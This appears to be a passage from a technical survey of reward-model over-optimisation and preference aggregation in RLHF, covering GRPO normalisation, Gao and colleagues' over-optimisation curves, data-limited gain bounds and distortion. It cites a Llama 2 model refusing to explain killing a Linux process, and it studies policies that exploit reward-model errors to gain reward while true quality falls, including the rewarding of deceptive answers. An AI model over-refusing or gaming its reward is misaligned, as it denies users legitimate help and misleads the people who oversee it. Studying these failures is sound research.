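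Normalisation cannot help when good responses are too rare to appear in a group. If the policy gives C once in a million responses and the reward model scores everything else the same, nearly every group has identical scores, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Rarity slows GRPO even when a group contains some good responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the update is still proportional to the standard deviation after dividing by it, and proportional to the variance without the division. If the success rate falls from 50% to 1%, the update shrinks by a factor of about 25 without division and about 5 with it, other things being equal.

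Normalisation also amplifies noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which gets the same influence as one with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the small differences are mostly errors in the reward model, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under this normalisation, the minimum error in the estimated gradient grows in proportion to one over the reward variance, so low variance makes updates noisy instead of small.

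Experiments also show that the division can do harm. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without it when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. Leaving it out makes training sensitive to the scale of the scores again, so *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which corrects the overall scale but keeps the differences between prompts.

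Razin and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to train with GRPO on the compressed true reward, but they did use GRPO to repeat their experiment with four public reward models. The best reward model still varied between policies, though for Llama-3.2-1B the differences among all four were within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B's own score again rose the most for every policy. Larger updates are unlikely to explain this rise, because the researchers sampled only two responses per prompt, and with two responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards preserves only which response scored higher.

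Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, take the opposite approach and reshape the scores to raise their variance. Their method keeps the average and never reverses the order of two responses, but it allows ties. For example, if four equally likely responses have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.085 to 0.25. They report faster training with GRPO. But if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, as it usually does, this cancels the increase in variance and leaves a coarser reward that no longer separates the best response from the second best. The speed-up would then need another explanation.

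### Different optimisers exploit different errors

Policy-gradient training also passes through different intermediate policies than tilting or best-of-N. In the example, tilting makes D grow faster than any other response. In policy-gradient training, a logit's rate of change is scaled by the response's own probability, which starts at only 1% for D.

Suppose a developer trains the simple policy, without a penalty, on the learned reward that scores D at 5. Solving the equations numerically shows that the policy first moves towards C, and its true value climbs above 1.8 while D's share stays near 1%. D takes over only much later, when A and B have almost disappeared, and the true value then drops to −3. With the same reward model, and so the same error, the highest true value is 0.75 with tilting and 1.44 with best-of-N.

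A real language model would be less protected because it uses the same weights for every prompt. If confident but false answers earn high scores on many prompts, training on the other prompts would also make D more likely on this one.

### The classic over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues gave the first detailed measurements of what happens as a developer pushes harder. They fitted simple formulas for the true gain, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

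- best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, with a governing the early rise in the gain and b the later decline. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

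Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at d = 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits win rates for methods such as direct preference optimization, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

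One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, best-of-N chose "A sponge", which had a learned score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. With N = 100, it chose a description of a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. But results on a single prompt are erratic, and with N = 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes with a true score of 0.55.

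Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed almost constant as the reward model grew, while the coefficient b fell, so the early rise was similar but the decline came later. A short test would therefore have missed most of the difference between small and large reward models. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

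Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the true reward at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In a later experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward rose with a penalty and collapsed without one. The two results are compatible if stopping early would have avoided the collapse.

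### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data and found that more data gave better policies, but they found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula for this effect.

In their theoretical model, there is a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

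σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only the KL budget. A standard inequality states that for any t > 0,

t · gain ≤ K + log(average of exp(t · (R − μ)) under the reference policy)

where R is the true reward of the chosen response and μ is the average reward. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so R is normally distributed and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a bound of K/t + tσ²/2 on the gain. The best choice of t makes this σ√(2K).

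The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response among those compared. The highest of n independent normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. Here the policy has about 2pM suitable responses to choose from, plus one option that gains nothing, so the same calculation gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

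Suppose p = 0.01. The data limit the gain to 3.90σ with 100,000 comparisons and 4.45σ with a million, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only 14%. The KL divergence at which the data become the tighter limit rises from 7.6 to 9.9, which for best-of-N corresponds, by the usual approximation, to an N about ten times larger.

These figures are upper bounds, and the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable can be much lower. Their construction compares every pair in a small set of responses, so M comparisons cover only about √(2M) responses. At p = 0.01, the main term in the achievable gain is about 1.7σ for 100,000 comparisons and 2.3σ for a million. The theory also doesn't predict a fall in the true reward. The bound is flat past the data limit because an ideal policy can leave the rest of its KL budget unused. An actual policy trained on an imperfect reward model may keep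 using its KL budget after the true reward peaks.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used it to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data. For each reward model, they measured the highest true gain from best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They then fitted a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) to the peak gains. The table gives R², the share of the variation each formula explained.

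| Reward model and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

With exact labels, R² was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three sizes, with both best-of-N and tilting. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, it was about 0.95 to 0.96. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, they do not distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. The height and slope were free parameters, so the fits test the formula's shape but not its predicted ceiling. Each increase in M added new prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human preferences.

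### Reading a score as a curve

Because the result changes with the amount of optimisation, a reward model should be evaluated by a curve that shows the policy's true value at each budget. For example, a coarse reward model might score B and C at 1 and A and D at 0. It would be 94% accurate on pairs from the reference policy, counting ties as half, while the reward model that scores D at 5 is 98% accurate. The table gives the true value of the best-of-N policy for each reward model, with ties broken at random.

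| N | Scores D at 5 | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 100 | −1.17 | 1.39 |

The curves cross at N = 12, so a developer who will use N = 4 should choose the first reward model, and one who will use N = 32 should choose the second. The first has the higher peak, but a developer has to know when to stop to reach it. The second has a flatter curve, so it is the safer choice for a developer who can't reliably check the true value during optimisation.

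Curves from real training runs cross too. Raychev and colleagues tuned policies to write stories, using language models as judges to compare two stories at a time. A separate model with 32 billion parameters served as the true reward and gave each policy an Elo rating. One judge, which reasoned before answering, agreed with this model on 60% of a fixed set of pairs. After the judge was trained for judging, it agreed on 83%. The policy tuned with the trained judge peaked at 803 points but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy tuned with the untrained judge had 542. The trained judge was therefore better for a developer who stopped at the peak, but slightly worse for one who trained to the end.

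Trained judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs than those that reasoned, but the policies trained on them peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. This result is less certain because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. The 32-billion-parameter evaluator also answered without reasoning, so it may make the same errors as the judges that did best. A smaller check with another evaluator model was inconclusive.

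The choice of horizontal axis can also change the verdict. Razin and colleagues' compressed true reward looks like a poor reward to train on when results are plotted against training steps, but a good one when they are plotted against KL divergence, because the policy reaches any given true reward with less change. Training steps are the better axis when computing time is the limit, and KL divergence is better when the developer wants to keep the policy close to its starting point. Because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N, Gao and colleagues also compared the two with the learned reward on the horizontal axis. The two methods look more alike on that axis, though reinforcement learning starts with a lower true reward but reaches a higher peak.

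Measuring a curve doesn't have to take much more compute than measuring a single score. Saved checkpoints from one training run cover every earlier stopping point, and one large pool of scored responses covers every smaller N. The developer still needs a gold reward model or new human labels to measure the true value at each point, and repeated runs to tell whether a crossing is real.

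## Whether the criteria match the aims of preference-based training

Regret and gain are differences in average true reward, so they are only as good as the true reward used to compute them. That reward can come from a gold reward model, an answer checker or human votes, but choosing among these doesn't settle what preference-based training should aim for. People disagree about which responses are good, so a developer has to decide how to combine their judgements. Liu and colleagues ask whether the goal should be the average person's utility, a subgroup's, each individual's, or a robust aggregate.

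### One example, several aims

In a new example, a prompt has only two responses, A and B. For 70% of people, A has a utility (a benefit to that person) of 1 and B has 0. For the other 30%, A has 0 and B has 4. The average utility is 0.7 for A and 1.2 for B, so B is better by 0.5.

Now suppose that each person compares A with B once, and that the Bradley–Terry model describes each person's choice. Members of the majority pick A 73.1% of the time and members of the minority 1.8% of the time. The pooled probability of choosing A is

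0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores A 0.07 higher than B, so best-of-N selection returns A whenever A is among the draws. More data would not change this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a similar example to show that the loss has no upper limit. The minority already choose B almost every time, so their choices would barely change even if they lost far more from A.

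Whether A is the wrong answer depends on the aim. The table lists five aims, with the best policy and a fitting criterion for each.

| Aim | Fitting criterion | Best policy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average benefit | Regret in average utility | Always B | 1.2 |
| Winning most comparisons | Regret in win rate | Always A | 0.7 |
| Matching a target distribution | KL divergence between target and policy | A 52%, B 48% | 0.94 |
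| Protecting the worst-off group | Regret in the lowest group average | A 80%, B 20% | 0.8 |
| Serving each person's own standards | Regret within each group | A for the majority, B for the minority | 1.9 |

The third row depends on an assumption about the target, explained below. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes another option, matching the policy's proportions to the population's. Here the policy would answer with A 70% of the time, for an average utility of 0.85.

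Average benefit is the aim closest to the usual definition of regret, but it assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. The example infers the size of a person's preference from how consistently they choose, but someone might choose consistently because the comparison is easy for them rather than because the outcome matters much to them. An average can also hide harm to a small group. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers a change that benefits most people by some amount and harms each member of a smaller group by the same amount. If the smaller group is 10% of the population and the amount is 1, the average rises by 0.8, although each member of that group is worse off by 1.

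Win rate avoids comparing utilities between people. Sriraman and Block prefer it partly because they doubt that a meaningful numerical true reward exists when people only compare responses. But their definition still assumes one true ranking, which a population may not have. Suppose a third of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no single scalar reward can represent such a cycle. A policy's win rate also depends on the policy it is compared with.

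### How a fitted reward combines people's choices

Aouad and colleagues explain why fitting discounts strong preferences. They assume that rewards are linear in a response's features and that the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. The fitted reward then orders responses by a weighted average of people's preferences. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the first response in a pair. This weight is largest for people who choose almost at random. In the two-group example, p(1 − p) is 0.20 for a member of the majority and 0.018 for a member of the minority.

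With more than two responses, the result also depends on which responses people compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which comparisons are unlimited and each response has its own adjustable score. The fitted scores then rank responses by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly drawn response. This is because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win probability equals its observed average, and the predicted average rises with the response's score.

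The Borda rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Many developers unintentionally use a different rule, because they replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues also describe how a reward model that must be linear in fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

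### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose because it sees only choices. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that a person with utilities u chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability

σ(η · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

The number η sets how reliably choices follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, which here stands for the temperature of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the largest possible value of

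(highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit) / (average utility of the learned policy)

over all populations, reference policies and KL limits, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the method never loses anything, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half of the achievable utility. In the two-group example, dividing the utilities by 4 and setting η = 4 leaves the choices unchanged, and always answering with A gives a ratio of 0.3/0.175, or 1.71.

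The bounds depend on a factor c:

c = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least c | At least c |
| Nash learning from human feedback | c | c |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | At least about η for large η, at most c² | Can grow exponentially in η |

If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6, c is 2.34 and c² is 5.5.

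No method can guarantee less than c because different populations can produce identical choices. Suppose that η = 4.6 and that 1% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 99% give the special response 0 and every other response about 0.0043. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so the population's choices split evenly on every pair of responses, and the comparisons don't show which response is special. If there are many responses, a method will almost certainly pick a different one and get an average utility of 0.0043 instead of 0.01.

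Nash learning from human feedback has no scalar reward. It looks for the policy whose worst win rate against any other policy within the KL limit is as high as possible. At the solution, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every such policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues convert this win rate into utility with an inequality that holds for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

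σ(η · (u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · (u − v/c)

Let u be a person's utility from the learned policy's response and v their utility from the best policy's response. The left side is at least zero when averaged over people and responses, so the learned policy's average utility must be at least 1/c of the best policy's. This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't help with every population. In the two-group example, Nash learning also answers with A, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons.

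### The KL limit and the choice of pairs

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse by ruling out the response that the reward model scores best and leaving only responses that it scores badly. A small example, based on the construction in Gölz and colleagues' proof, has three responses and η = 4.6.

| Response | Utility for 96.5% of people | Utility for 3.5% of people | Average utility | Wins against R |
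|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.35% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.035 | 4.43% |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.965 | – |

Suppose people choose response P over response Q 71% of the time, but 99.8% of the responses offered for comparison are a third response, R. The fitted scores then depend almost entirely on how P and Q do against R, so Q gets a slightly higher score than P. Without a KL limit this does no harm, because R has both the highest score and the highest average utility. Now suppose the reference policy almost never gives R and otherwise divides its answers equally between P and Q. With a KL limit of log 2, the policy can't make R common, but it can move almost entirely to Q. The learned policy then has about a sixth of the average utility it could have had by moving to P. In a similar construction at η = 10, it has 1/500 of the average utility it could have had.

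Filling the data with near-copies of R has the same effect as showing R very often. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could happen unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

The losses above arise even when the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. When the draws are not independent, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any value of η. They left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) answers this for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. In a representative range of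 penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly as η · B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. Without a mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate. This is another reason to collect comparisons on responses that the policy can realistically give.

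### What the worst case leaves out

Distortion doesn't show how often bad cases occur. It is also a ratio, so it can be large even when the loss is small. In the population with the special response, a ratio of 2.34 corresponds to a loss of less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two-group example has a smaller ratio, 1.71, but a loss of 0.125. A developer who cares about the size of the loss would learn more from regret.

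The definition also applies to one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited comparisons, so it leaves out errors in generalising to new prompts, which much reward-model research tries to reduce. Gölz and colleagues add that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for success with a diverse population.

Distortion measured with real ratings has been much lower than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the outcome with held-out ratings. They calculated distortion separately for several groups. With Nash learning, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.28, so this group lost about 22% of the utility available from the best single policy for it. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the possible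 answers to a prompt, so the losses for a language model could be quite different.

Brodkey and colleagues also tested a method that can give different groups different policies. It learns from one comparison per person and allows groups to overlap. It reduced the worst group's average distortion to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues prove the same bound for each group, c, that Nash learning has for the whole population, and a stronger one for groups whose members want similar things. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. However, the number of comparisons needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

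Personalisation also changes which comparator is fair. In the two-group example, a policy that gives each group its preferred response has an average utility of 1.9, while the best single policy has 1.2. The personalised policy's regret against the best single policy would be −0.7, which would show that personalisation helped, but not whether each group got the best policy for its members. The comparator should have access to the same user information as the policy. A developer can arrange this by treating that information as part of the prompt. General accuracy is a poor guide to personalised performance, since even a benchmark built for personal preferences has only weakly predicted tuning outcomes.

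### A target distribution instead of a maximum

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) rejects reward maximisation as the starting point. It argues that many guarantees for RLHF are circular, since they prove that a method approaches the best solution of the RLHF objective without justifying that objective. It also describes a dilemma about the KL penalty. More data should let a developer rely less on the reference policy, but if the penalty's weight β is fixed, the tuned policy stays tied to the reference policy no matter how much data there is. If β shrinks to zero, the tuned policy ends up putting all its probability on the top-scoring response.

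The alternative is to assume that an ideal language model, π*, exists and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = π*(y₁ | x)^γ / (π*(y₁ | x)^γ + π*(y₂ | x)^γ)

Taking logarithms shows that this is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of γ · log π*(y | x). A fitted reward r̂ therefore gives an estimate of π*, with probabilities proportional to exp(r̂(x, y) / γ). The criterion is the KL divergence of the learned policy from π*, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the paper's assumptions, where n is the number of comparisons.

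Regret and this criterion can rank policies in opposite orders. With the true rewards of the four-response example and γ = 1, the target policy answers with A 9% of the time, B 24%, C 66% and D 0.4%. Its average reward is 1.55, so this ideal policy has a regret of 0.45 relative to always answering with C. Always answering with C has no regret, but its divergence from the target is infinite because it never gives the other responses. KL-regularised regret and regret against a tilted policy are closer to distribution matching, although their target depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

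One of the paper's three methods is close to ordinary RLHF, with an entropy bonus that keeps the policy from collapsing. In a summarisation test with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred the method's summaries to human-written ones 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.0% for RLHF, with standard deviations of about one point. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 73.0% and 72.0%. These results show that the method is competitive, but they measure win rate and not closeness to the target, because nobody knows the target for real prompts.

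The assumption linking choices to the target is also open to objection. Suppose there are only two answers, and people choose the correct one 95% of the time. With γ = 1, the ideal model would give the incorrect answer 5% of the time. Setting γ to 0.5 reduces this to 0.3%, but the developer has to set γ because the choices do not determine it. The assumption also causes difficulty when answers differ in length. If people prefer a detailed explanation to a one-word reply, the ideal model must give that exact explanation more often than the one-word reply. But any particular long text is usually very improbable, even for a model that nearly always writes long explanations. Matching a distribution seems more suitable for creative writing, where variety is valuable, than for questions with one right answer.

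### When a single score is a workable summary

The usual defence of a single scalar reward is that it works well enough. Lambert and Calandra criticise current practice in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), but concede that the success of systems such as ChatGPT shows the existing objective to be effective. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* draws a similar conclusion from theory. According to its plain-language summary, RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have different preferences.

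Aouad and colleagues give a condition under which one score can order responses correctly by average utility. Individual utilities must differ from the average symmetrically, with deviations in one direction as common as equal deviations in the other. The response that wins most pooled choices then has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator therefore chooses the reward that orders as many pairs as possible the way people did, ignoring the size of the score gaps. Ordinary fitting can get the order wrong even when the symmetry condition holds.

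They tested both methods on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The ordinary fit disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. So even with the ordinary fit, a single score matched the average preference on most pairs. The two-group example breaks the symmetry condition because it has a large group with a weak preference and a small group with a strong opposing one. The sign estimator would also choose A there. This pattern seems most likely on prompts where an answer mildly pleases most people but seriously harms or offends a few.

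A single score also relies on the standard assumption, described by Halpern and colleagues, that annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared judgement. Agreement rates cannot confirm this. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would arise if everyone chose the better response 84% of the time and made random mistakes otherwise, but also if 84% of labelers always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other. Averaging more labels removes the mistakes in the first case, but in the second it overrules a minority who made none.

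Asking each person more than one question can help separate these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of annotator in the population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a related result for rankings of three or more responses. With this information, a developer could pursue aims other than average benefit. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. A developer who wants broad approval would choose the first, but couldn't tell which it was from one comparison per person.

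Random errors are also easier to handle than shared ones. *RLHS* (2025) describes how people who judge an answer by its immediate impression can reward deceptive or inaccurate information that serves them badly later. Adding annotators would not correct this if they all judged too early. The paper's remedy is to simulate what happens after the user acts on the answer and show the evaluator that outcome before asking for feedback.

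### Failures that regret can and cannot detect

Lambert and Calandra gave an early account of these gaps, which they call objective mismatch. The term comes from research on agents that learn a model of their environment, where a more accurate model does not always lead to better performance on the task. In RLHF, they distinguish three activities with separate measures:

- training the reward model, measured by agreement with held-out preferences
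- training the policy, measured by the learned reward
- evaluating the finished model, measured by benchmarks or human preferences

Developers often assume that progress on one measure brings progress on the others. As one example of the result, Lambert and Calandra cite a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it treated stopping a program as killing a living creature. They suggest that the underlying cause may be the lack of a formal objective for human preferences.

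Regret connects the first two activities because it measures how a reward model's errors affect the policy. It can detect a reward model that is accurate on its training data but produces a poor policy when optimised, like the one that overrates D in the four-response example. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* calls this fault error-regret mismatch.

Regret is measured against a chosen standard of quality, so it cannot show that the standard is wrong. Suppose an experimenter in the two-group example fits a gold reward model to the pooled choices and treats it as the true reward. A policy that always answers with A then has no regret. A second reward model that somehow learned the average utilities would lead to a policy that answers with B, whose measured regret would be 0.07. The second model would score worse even though it better reflects average benefit, and a larger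 gold model or more comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

Human votes on the finished policies would not reveal the problem either, because the policy that answers with A would win 51.7% of votes against the policy that answers with B. Gölz and colleagues argue that the top model on Chatbot Arena, which combines votes with the same Bradley–Terry fit that RLHF uses, might be considerably less useful to the average user than a model ranked below it. The votes are still good evidence of which policy people choose more often, which is enough if the aim is to win comparisons.

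Detecting that a standard is wrong requires information that the original comparisons lack. In the two-group example, ratings of how much a response helped would reveal the minority's strong preference if people use the rating scale in similar ways. Separate results for each group would show who loses when the policy always answers with A. If people judge answers too early, a developer would need to ask them again after they have acted on the advice.
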